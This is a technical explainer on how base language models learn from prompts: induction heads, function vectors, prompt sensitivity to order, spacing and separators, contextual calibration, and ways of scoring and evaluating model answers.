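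Suppose the demonstrations are pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and the aim is to find weights w such that w·x predicts y. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, where η is the size of the step. The prediction for a new input x is then:

η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

A simplified attention head can compute exactly this by measuring the match between x and each xᵢ, weighting each answer yᵢ by that match and adding up the results. One layer can therefore perform the equivalent of one training step, and a stack of layers can perform several.

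*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reports that attention-only models trained on simple regression problems learn to perform gradient descent, and that deeper ones learn an accelerated version. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers instead use a faster method that also accounts for how the slope of the error changes.

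Both sides of this dispute rely on models trained on regression problems, and a base model trained on web pages may work differently. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) cites evidence from Dai and colleagues that connects gradient descent to classification in large language models. The gradient-descent theory is still much less secure for these models than for small ones. Unlike the simplest Bayesian account, it explains how a model could fit a mapping that was not in its training data.

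### Induction heads

The best-understood mechanism for using a prompt is a circuit of two attention heads that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied at the AI company Anthropic. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The circuit predicts the next word in these steps:

1. An attention head in an early layer adds to each token's vector a note of which token came before it. The vector for "sat" now records that "cat" preceded it.
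2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer, the induction head, looks for a token whose note says "cat". It finds "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it does not depend on remembering common phrases. It also works with approximate matches, so it can treat "grape shark" and "fig panda" as instances of one pattern. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit can count exact matches when its attention is sharply focused and also use shorter and looser matches as its attention becomes more diffuse.

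Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form suddenly, early in training, just as models get much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When they changed the models' architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement happened at that time too. They proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, but they had causal evidence only for small models and mainly correlations for large ones.

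Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested the causal role of induction heads in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B. They ablated, or disabled, attention heads by replacing each head's output with its average output. One task was to label letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated, like "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. With ten examples, Llama 3 got 91.3 per cent right. Disabling the 1 per cent of heads that scored highest on matching earlier tokens, about 10 out of 1,024, cut this to 59.7 per cent, where chance is 50. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers left it at 85.9 per cent.

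The effect carried over to ordinary language tasks. When Llama 3 had to judge whether a sentence was subjective, disabling these heads removed 63.8 per cent of its gain from ten examples, while disabling random heads removed 11.8 per cent. On a sentiment task, disabling these heads removed more than the whole gain, so the model did worse with examples than without them. In a separate test, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads running but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones. This lowered accuracy on the letter-repetition task to 65.3 per cent, nearly as low as when the heads were disabled.

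### Function vectors and task vectors

Copying cannot fully explain how models learn from a prompt. After "early -> late" and "empty -> full", the right continuation of "hot ->" is "cold", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Two groups found in 2023 that models condense the demonstrations into a vector that represents the task.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted such a vector from base models in four steps:

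1. They ran the model on many prompts that demonstrated one task, such as giving antonyms, and averaged each attention head's output at the last token.
2. They ran it on prompts with shuffled answers, on which it often failed. They replaced one head's output with its average from the first step and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
3. They repeated this for every head and kept those with the largest average effect across tasks. In GPT-J they kept 10 of 448.
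4. They added up these heads' average outputs for the task. The sum is its function vector.

They then added the vector to the model's internal state, about a third of the way up the layers, while the model processed a different prompt. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over six tasks.

| Base model | No demonstrations | With vector | Shuffled answers | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
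| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten proper demonstrations, so they measure how much of the few-shot ability the vector reproduces. The vector also works in ordinary prose. Adding the antonym vector raised the rate at which GPT-J completed "When I think of x, I usually" with the opposite of x from zero to 61.1 per cent. Adding a vector in the last layers has much less effect, which suggests that the vector triggers processing in later layers and does not contain the answers.

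Hendel and colleagues took a single vector from the arrow token after a dummy query and inserted it at the arrow in a prompt with a real query and no demonstrations. Across 18 simple tasks, models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families kept about 80 to 90 per cent of their few-shot accuracy, compared with 10 to 20 per cent without the vector.

Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the vector and the prompt conflict. When the demonstrations showed "give the next letter" and the inserted vector was for "convert to upper case", the model gave the upper-case letter 77 per cent of the time. When the demonstrations showed the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. So when the model produces an answer, it relies mostly on its summary of the demonstrations. However, all the tasks had one-token answers, and one vector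 probably could not represent a task with several parts.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations, which would make it similar to the sum in the gradient-descent account. Other work connects task vectors to the Bayesian account. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes and found that their task vectors represented the posterior over tasks. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the Bayesian account to large language models, using one Bayesian model to describe the effects of both prompts and vectors added to a model's activations. The theories of what a model computes and the findings about its parts therefore partly describe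 the same process.

### Which heads matter most

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with the heads that carry function vectors in 12 base models of 70 million to 7 billion weights. Disabling function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than disabling induction heads did, and the difference grew with model size. The two groups hardly overlap, and in seven of the models the top 2 per cent of each had no head in common. But function-vector heads also score fairly high as induction heads, so disabling one kind can easily disable some of the other. When they left the top function-vector heads intact, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion weights lowered accuracy no more than disabling random heads.

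This contradicts Crosbie and Shutova, who did not separate the two kinds of head. Their attention-blocking experiment doesn't show which kind is responsible. Todd and colleagues found that function-vector heads also attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations, so blocking that attention could disable both mechanisms. The results may also differ because of the tasks. A model labelling letter patterns "Foo" and "Bar" can do little except match and copy, while most of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks draw on knowledge from training.

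The disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes largely from the choice of measure. They compared how well models predict the 500th token of a text with how well they predict the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, although they mattered less for few-shot accuracy. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also found that function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy in three models with different architectures, including one that reuses its layers. In the two less conventional models, induction heads eventually became more important for predicting later tokens.

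Induction heads may still be needed for function-vector heads to form. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but no heads changed in the opposite direction.

Attention heads are also only part of the mechanism. Each layer has a feed-forward block that transforms every token's vector separately. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) disabled the strongest induction head in each of several small open models and then the feed-forward block in the same layer. Disabling the block reduced copying from context as much or more. In Pythia 70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the block and by 1.41 without the head.

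### What the accounts predict about reliability

On the Bayesian account, a prompt is unreliable when it leaves doubt about the task. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) argues that this doubt, as well as pretraining, limits performance once a model is in use. A demonstration that rules out the competing task removes the doubt, but adding demonstrations that fit both tasks does not help. A mislabelled demonstration counts as evidence for the wrong task. In the worked example, a demonstration that favours the wrong task by four to one would cancel one good demonstration, whatever the query.

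In the gradient-descent sum, each demonstration counts in proportion to its similarity to the query. A wrong label should therefore do the most harm on queries that resemble the mislabelled example and little on others. The same prompt could be reliable for one kind of input and poor for another, and an average score would hide the difference. A researcher could test between the two predictions by mislabelling one example and comparing the errors on similar and dissimilar queries. Bertsch and colleagues found that similar examples help most in short prompts, which fits the gradient-descent prediction better, at least for tasks with many labels. But induction heads would produce the same pattern, since they also work by matching.

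If a model relies on induction heads, the distance it has to copy across should matter too. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary models with 1.7 billion weights got worse at repeating a random sequence as the gap between the original and the repeat grew, even within the length they were trained on. Early demonstrations in a long prompt could therefore have less influence than late ones, although both count equally in the worked example.

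Task vectors imply that a model can fail by forming a poor summary of good demonstrations. Todd and colleagues' vectors gave GPT-J an average accuracy of 40.0 per cent without demonstrations across 20 other prompt layouts, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points, so the summary carries over only partly to a new layout. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) cites evidence that different ways of prompting for the same task produce different internal representations of it. A user who replaces demonstrations with an instruction may therefore be relying on a different mechanism, and would have to test the new prompt from scratch.

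## Why prompts that mean the same give different answers

Base models often lack stability across equivalent prompts. Their accuracy can change a lot when a user swaps two demonstrations, drops a colon or adds a space, which researchers call prompt sensitivity. To measure it, they write several prompts with the same meaning, run a model on the same test questions with each one, and compare the scores. The spread is the gap between the best score and the worst:

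spread = max A(pᵢ) − min A(pᵢ)

Here A(pᵢ) is the accuracy with prompt pᵢ. If three layouts of a prompt score 82, 74 and 61 per cent, the spread is 21 points.

The best-known findings date from 2021 to 2023 and come mostly from base models. Most later tests used instruction-tuned models, so those tests are weaker evidence about newer base models.

### One extra space

A space at the end of a prompt, which a reader can't see on the page, can change a base model's answer. In an Alignment Forum post about labelling data with base models, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues give an example in which the model continues "The capital of France is" with " Paris". With one space added to the end of the prompt, it writes "1300KM from Spain".

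A space at the end of a prompt can change the answer because of the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Llama's tokenizer usually attaches a space to the word that follows it, so " Paris", with its space, is a single token. If the prompt ends in a space, that space becomes its own token, and the next token has to begin without one. Training text rarely contains a separate space token followed by a word, because the tokenizer would have joined the two. Numbers are the exception, so a number becomes the most likely continuation, and the model then writes a phrase that fits the number.

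Shrivastava and colleagues found a trailing space in the prompts of an earlier study, which had base models label statements as true or false. With the space and no demonstrations, the most likely next tokens were mostly numbers. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly when there were no demonstrations, and more when there were randomly labelled ones.

### The order of the demonstrations

The order of the demonstrations made no difference in the Bayesian worked example, but it can matter a great deal in real models. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four labelled film reviews, two positive and two negative, on base models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. Some orders gave more than 85 per cent accuracy, while others gave about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

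An order of examples that worked well with one model often worked poorly with another. One order scored 88.7 per cent with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6 per cent with the 0.8-billion version. Across the 24 orders, the scores of the smallest and largest GPT-3 models tested had a correlation of 0.05. Larger models were less sensitive to order on some tasks. With the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on film reviews, but still 7.3 points on separating subjective from objective sentences.

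Bad orders usually led the model to give nearly every input the same label. Lu and colleagues used this pattern to choose orders without labelled test data. They had the model write new inputs after each order, pooled these inputs, and picked the orders under which the model's predicted labels were most balanced. This raised accuracy by a relative 13 per cent on average across eleven tasks. The method would probably do worse on a task where one label is much more common than the others.

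Newer results are more mixed. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which studied small open models including Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3, found that the attention heads that read the demonstrations still attend more to late ones. The last position received about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first (a log difference of 0.5 to 0.85). Other heads counteract this bias, and reshuffling twelve demonstrations did not change the average margin by which the models favoured an answer, though individual answers could still have changed.

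Order may matter more when the demonstrations contain worked reasoning. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reshuffled each set of demonstrations five times. Accuracy varied little between orders for Qwen2.5 14B on tasks without reasoning, but for Qwen3 14B on reasoning tasks, the variation grew as the prompt got longer.

### Label counts, late labels and common words

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, traced much of GPT-3's instability to three biases. In one test, they prompted the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with two example film reviews, one negative and one positive. It classified 88.5 per cent of test reviews correctly when the negative example came first, but only 51.3 per cent when the positive one did.

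One cause is majority-label bias, a tendency to repeat whichever answer is most common in the prompt. Given a single demonstration, GPT-3 often just repeated its label, which explains why one demonstration sometimes made the model worse than none. The bias also affected factual questions. When the prompt contained four facts, half of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, about twice as often as they should have.

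Recency bias favours answers near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the bias towards the most frequent answer. After three positive reviews and a final negative one, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90 per cent of test reviews negative. Both biases would make sense in ordinary documents, where a word that has just appeared is more likely to appear again, but they are harmful in a few-shot prompt, where the examples are usually independent.

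The third is common-token bias, which comes from pretraining rather than the demonstrations. GPT-3 is more likely to answer with common words. On a balanced set of articles with 14 categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often it chose a category correlated at 0.67 with how often the category's name appeared on the web. A user can therefore improve a prompt by choosing labels that are about equally common, as well as by balancing and mixing the demonstrations.

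### Spacing, casing and separators

The layout of a prompt can matter as much as its demonstrations. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) used a small grammar to define equivalent layouts. Each field of a prompt has a name such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. The grammar can change the separator, the capitalization, the spacing between fields and the numbering style, but not the words. They varied only the layout, keeping the demonstrations and their order fixed.

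The study tested Llama 2 and Falcon base models and one instruction-tuned model on 53 tasks, with ten sampled layouts per task. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures understate the problem, because trying more layouts can widen the spread but never narrow it. With 320 layouts and one demonstration, the median for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was 17.1 points. The instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2, though with a different scoring method.

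Single changes could have very large effects on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. In one task, the model had to say whether a passage contained a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion:

| Layout | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| `passage:{}` then `answer:{}` on a new line | 4.3% |
| `passage {}` then `answer {}` on a new line | 82.6% |

With the colon layout, the model chose wrong answers more often than it would have by guessing randomly among the four options, which would score about 25 per cent. In another task, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4 to 71.4 per cent.

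These effects are hard to predict. Sclar and colleagues found that when they made two small layout changes in a row, both moved accuracy in the same direction about a third of the time, as would happen if the layouts were in random order. A user therefore can't expect to find a good layout by improving a bad one step by step. Good layouts also don't carry over well from model to model. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models beat the other by at least 2 points, another layout reversed the result by at least as much about 14 per cent of the time.

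Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, found similar problems in newer instruction-tuned models. They varied only the character between demonstrations, trying 30 options such as a line break, a comma or a hash sign. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, scores varied by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B.

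A larger model was not reliably steadier. Moving from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B narrowed the spread on MMLU only slightly, to 16.1 points, and widened it from 29.1 to 40.0 points on a test of common sense. Some of the 30 characters are odd choices, however, and most people would use a line break anyway. The line break was the best option on MMLU for Llama 3.1 8B and nearly the best for the 70B version. But Qwen2.5 scored about 12.6 points lower with a line break than with an exclamation mark, so even a conventional choice needs testing.

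One reason may be that the separator affects which parts of the prompt the model attends to. On a task where Llama 3.1 8B had to look up an entry in a list, using a line break instead of a space increased attention to the correct key by 25 per cent.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose a more general explanation. If h₀ and h₁ are a model's internal states for two prompts with the same meaning, then to a first approximation:

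|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖gradient at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The left side is the difference in the log-probability of the answer y. The gradient measures how strongly small changes in the state affect that log-probability. If the model brought equivalent prompts close together, the last term would be small and so would the difference. In an image classifier, pictures of the same kind of object move closer together through most of the layers. Liu and Chu found that small language models, including Pythia and GPT-2 base models, push equivalent prompts further apart.

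The inequality gives only an upper limit, so a large gap between states doesn't prove that the answers will differ. The approximation is also least accurate when the states are far apart. Liu and Chu found better evidence by forcing the two states to match at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced sensitivity.

### How much of the problem is scoring

Some apparent changes in accuracy between prompts come from how researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven instruction-tuned models with 12 wordings of each prompt. On a set of school science questions, they first scored Gemma 2 9B by the probabilities it gave to the answer options. Its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they instead let the model write its answer and had another language model grade it, the standard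 deviation fell to 0.5 points.

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, found the same kind of problem in generated answers. Four instruction-tuned models answered questions in five output formats, and the average spread across formats ranged from 2.4 points for Qwen2.5 72B to 76.3 for Phi-4. When told to reply in JSON, a strict data format, Phi-4 began 85 per cent of its replies with a code-block marker. The scoring software could read only 2.8 per cent of the replies and marked the rest wrong. This is a scoring error if the goal is to compare what models know, but a real failure if a program has to read the output.

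Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity comes largely from rigid scoring. Their results support this for the average scores of the models they tested, but less so for individual answers. When human graders checked a sample of the answers, only 73 per cent of questions got the same verdict under all 12 wordings. The rest switched between right and wrong at least once, but these changes largely cancelled out in the average. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a thesis on instruction tuning, Sadrieh finds the same pattern across four models. On average, 54 per cent of the variation in results on individual examples came from the particular combination of wording and example, and few wordings were best or worst throughout.

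The argument about scoring also applies less clearly to base models. Sclar and colleagues found even larger spreads when they checked generated text than when they compared the options' probabilities, although their text check was itself strict. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found base models more sensitive than their instruction-tuned versions. Base models are therefore likely to be more sensitive to prompt changes than Hua and colleagues' results suggest.

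### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the three label biases often add up to a simple shift towards one answer. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" too high a probability for most inputs. Requiring a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5 before accepting "positive" would have brought accuracy to 94 per cent. Their method, contextual calibration, estimates the shift without labelled test data. It works like zeroing a kitchen scale before weighing something:

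1. Keep the demonstrations, but put a content-free input such as "N/A" where the query would go. Record the probability of each label, written cᵢ.
2. Put in the real query and record the probability of each label, pᵢ.
3. Divide each pᵢ by cᵢ, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

qᵢ = (pᵢ / cᵢ) / Σⱼ (pⱼ / cⱼ)

4. Choose the label with the highest qᵢ.

Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 on an empty input, and 0.6 and 0.4 on a real review. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for the empty input gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for "positive" and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for "negative". Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes from positive to negative. The review lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.7 to 0.6, and the correction counts that drop as evidence for "negative".

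Zhao and colleagues calibrated the model using its average probabilities for three content-free inputs ("N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string). With four demonstrations, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on sorting news articles from 61.0 to 85.9 per cent. It also usually reduced the variation between sets of demonstrations. It made little difference where the model was already accurate, and in a few cases it lowered the score slightly.

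The correction depends on the content-free input being neutral. On film reviews with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5 per cent without calibration, 69.1 when the neutral input was "the", and 79.4 when it was "the man." *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that such methods have problems on tasks with several sentences per input when they estimate the bias badly. Batch Calibration instead estimates the bias from a batch of real, unlabelled inputs.

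Calibration can't repair every prompt, even with an accurate estimate of the bias. With two labels, it multiplies the odds of "positive" by the same number for every query, in this example 0.3/0.7. This can move the dividing line between positive and negative, but it doesn't change how the model ranks the reviews from most to least positive, so it can't fix a ranking that a bad layout has made wrong. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that calibration greatly improved GPT-2's accuracy but left large differences between example orders. It also fits Sadrieh's result, because one correction per prompt can't fully offset effects that depend on the individual example.

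Calibration also assumes that the model should have no preference between labels before it sees the query. If only one email in a hundred is spam, a preference for "not spam" is useful, and removing it would probably cause false alarms. The user needs access to the label probabilities, which not every hosting service provides. For longer answers, Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token.

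### Other remedies

A user can run the same query with several prompt layouts or example orders and average the probabilities. If three versions give "positive" 0.8, 0.45 and 0.7, the average is 0.65, so the answer no longer depends on the unusual version alone. If the versions err independently, averaging four of them halves the standard deviation of the error. Averaging does not remove errors the versions share, such as a preference for common words.

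The 2026 evidence for averaging is indirect. Sadrieh found that few wordings are best or worst on every example, so different wordings should lead to different mistakes, which averaging requires. But the variety has to come from the prompts. When Mehta took a majority vote over five runs of the same prompt, accuracy was on average 0.8 points lower than without the vote. Averaging also multiplies the compute needed for each answer by the number of prompts.

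**Naming the separator.** Su and colleagues added a short line to the prompt identifying the character that separated the demonstrations. This raised average accuracy for all three instruction-tuned models tested, but did not always reduce how much accuracy varied from one character to another. The table gives the average accuracy over all 30 characters, in per cent, and the spread, in percentage points.

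| Model and test | Average, unnamed | Average, named | Spread, unnamed | Spread, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 39.8 | 42.7 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU | 73.7 | 76.5 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 49.7 | 63.9 | 23.5 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, common sense | 29.9 | 57.8 | 29.1 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, common sense | 52.2 | 77.8 | 40.0 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, common sense | 81.7 | 83.1 | 5.1 | 2.1 |

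On the common-sense test, naming the separator nearly doubled the 8B model's average score, but the spread between separators grew because some benefited much more than others. Mehta's 2026 results also offer some support for being explicit about the output. Of the five output formats, the one with explicit start and end markers around the answer scored highest most often, in 12 of 28 combinations of model and task. These tests measured how well models follow an instruction, which a base model may do less well.

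Early studies gave little reason to expect that more demonstrations would reduce prompt sensitivity. Zhao and colleagues still saw large variation with 16 demonstrations, and Sclar and colleagues saw it with five. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* found that sensitivity fell substantially between no demonstrations and one, so the first may bring much of the benefit. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* suggests that longer prompts make order matter less for simple labelling but more for worked reasoning. Extra demonstrations don't necessarily solve layout problems either, as Su and colleagues found that the choice between a space and a line break still mattered greatly with ten.

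**Training across formats.** A developer can also fine-tune a model on several versions of each question. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. GLM4-9B answered 12.08 per cent of questions correctly in all four formats before this training and 19.61 per cent afterwards. Training only on multiple-choice questions brought little benefit. Rewriting about 30 per cent of the training questions was often enough to get most of the gain. After training, the model still got about four out of five questions wrong in at least one format. The study varied only the type of question, not its spacing or punctuation.

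Training on several wordings at once can also produce conflicting updates. Sadrieh found that for 57 per cent of the trained weights, at least two wordings pushed the weight in opposite directions. Mixing wordings without resolving these conflicts raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation on individual examples. Resolving them when combining the updates nearly halved that variation in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

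Su and colleagues report that fine-tuning the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with random separators did not help. The model's spread on MMLU was 2.2 points after this training, but it was only 1.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning, so there was little room to show a benefit. The result is weak evidence about whether this kind of training would help a model that is sensitive to begin with, as many base models are.

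## How to measure whether a prompt works reliably

To test a prompt, a researcher runs it on questions with known answers and counts the correct replies. A base model gives probabilities and text that may run on past the answer, so the score depends on how the researcher extracts an answer from that output. It also depends on how they chose the prompt and the questions.

### Reading an answer off a base model

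Suppose the test includes this multiple-choice question:

```
Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?
 A. oxygen
 B. carbon dioxide
 C. nitrogen
 D. helium
Answer:
```

A researcher can score a model's answer to a multiple-choice question by letting the model write a reply and having software search it for an answer. They can also compare the probabilities of " A", " B", " C" and " D" as the next token. Or they can leave out the list of options and compare the probabilities of the full answers, such as " oxygen" and " carbon dioxide", straight after the question.

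Generated text is closest to what a user would get, but a poor rule for finding the answer in that text can badly distort the score. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small instruction-tuned models to reason step by step about school science questions. Their software counted a reply as correct only if the reply or its last line began with the right letter. The average score was 14.2 per cent, below the 25 per cent or so expected from guessing. When they searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is", the average rose to 75.5 per cent.

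Base models probably have the same problem. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, tested base models on conversational questions about a passage. Gemma 3 27B scored 12.4 when it wrote its answers and 95.8 when it chose them from a list, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 73.9 and 95.1. Gemma's low score for written answers is more likely due to a mismatch between the format of its replies and the format the software required. Writing answers is harder than choosing them, but that doesn't explain why Gemma did so much worse than Llama only when writing.

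Comparing the letters' probabilities avoids the search, but it ignores everything else the model might write. If " B" has a probability of 0.02, each other letter has less, and " The" has 0.9, this method records B as the answer even though the model would rarely write it.

Comparing full answers has a different problem. Long answers tend to lose to short ones, because each extra token lowers the probability. Length normalisation divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, or by the number of characters:

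length-normalised score = log P(a|q) / (number of tokens in a)

Here a is the answer and q the question. The mutual-information score instead measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer:

mutual-information score = log ( P(a|q) / P(a) )

P(a) is the probability of the same answer after a neutral text such as "Answer:", with no question. Contextual calibration makes a similar correction.

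*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water and has to choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The table uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Answer | Tokens | P(a\|q) | P(a) | Raw log-probability | Length-normalised | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
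| cup | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | **−4.61** | −4.61 | −0.69 |
| puddle | 1 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | −5.52 | −5.52 | 2.08 |
| coffee cup | 2 | 0.002 | 0.004 | −6.21 | **−3.11** | −0.69 |
| whirlpool bath | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | −7.60 | −3.80 | **3.91** |

Each method picks a different answer, and only mutual information picks the sensible one. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase, so its probability stays low even after a question that makes it 50 times more likely. It also competes with words that aren't on the list. If the model gives most of the probability to "bathtub", little is left for "whirlpool bath", which means nearly the same thing. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. They report that GPT-3 scores "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but scores "Canada" higher if the other option is written "U.S. of A."

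No formula is best for every test. These are Holtzman and colleagues' zero-shot scores for the largest GPT-3, a base model, in per cent:

| Test | Raw | Length-normalised | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science facts (OpenBookQA) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| Continuing a passage (HellaSwag) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| Easy school science (ARC-Easy) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

Scoring the answer options without showing the model the question takes little effort and is worth doing for any new prompt. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 got 62.2 per cent this way and at most 61.1 per cent when it saw the question. A score of 61 per cent on that set is therefore no evidence that the model used the question.

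### Weak models and the letter format

To answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, a model has to work out the answer, find it in the list and produce its label. Ordinary documents give a base model less practice at this than at continuing a sentence with a fact. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion weights, using both letters and full answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the eight weakest models scored above chance with full answers but near chance with letters, because they could answer some of the questions but could not use the letter format.

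The full-answer format is worse for strong models. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7 per cent with letters and 69.0 per cent with full answers on the same questions. The full-answer format doesn't show the model the list of options, so the model can't compare them, and the wording it is most likely to produce may not be among them. The format also can't handle an option such as "none of the above".

Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424's MMLU scores through its training. Its score when answering by letter stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, then overtook its score with full answers, which levelled off. A researcher who had used only letters would have seen no sign of knowledge early on, then a sudden jump that was partly due to the model learning the format.

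Differences in format also make published scores hard to compare. Meta reported 78.6 per cent for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, while a public leaderboard reported 60.2 per cent. Both used 25 demonstrations, but Meta scored answer letters and the leaderboard scored the full text of the answers.

OLMES is a standard meant to end this confusion. For each test, it fixes the wording and five hand-picked demonstrations with a balanced mix of labels. It puts a space before each letter in the list of options, so that the letter is the same token there as after "Answer:". It normalises scores by mutual information where the options contain unusual phrases, and by number of characters for most of the other tests. It doesn't normalise the yes-or-no test, because dividing by characters would favour "yes", which has one more letter than "no". OLMES then tests each model in both formats and keeps the better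 score.

Keeping the better of two scores slightly inflates the result for a model that is guessing in both formats, but that error is small compared with the error from testing a model in a format it can't use. A larger limitation is that OLMES uses one fixed prompt per test, which makes scores comparable between models but doesn't measure how much those scores would change with another prompt.

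*Olmo 3* extends this approach to a suite of 43 tasks for base models, OlmoBaseEval. Small models score near chance on many tasks even with a suitable format, so the suite includes an easy version that measures bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer | question) / (length of the answer in bytes)

Suppose a model's probability for the correct answer, "carbon dioxide" (14 bytes), rises from 0.001 to 0.01 while a wrong option stays at 0.02. The wrong option is still more probable, so accuracy does not change, but bits per byte on the correct answer fall from 0.71 to 0.47. Bits per byte can therefore help a user compare prompts that all score near chance on a task, though it does not show whether any of them would produce a correct answer.

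The Olmo team also checked which tests were too noisy to use. They compared the score differences between ten other base models with the score fluctuations over the last 50 checkpoints of a single training run. They removed the yes-or-no test because models swung between answering mostly yes and mostly no. They also kept four tests out of development and ran them on Olmo 3 only at its release. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, had urged all developers to hold back some tests and declare which ones.

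### Prompts tuned on hidden examples

Prompts need to be tested on held-out questions, which were not used to write or choose them. Researchers may call a method five-shot because the prompt contains five demonstrations, even if they used hundreds of other labelled examples to choose its wording. Perez, Kiela and Cho call this tuned few-shot learning in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021). In true few-shot learning, researchers have only the few examples and must use them for everything, including choosing the prompt.

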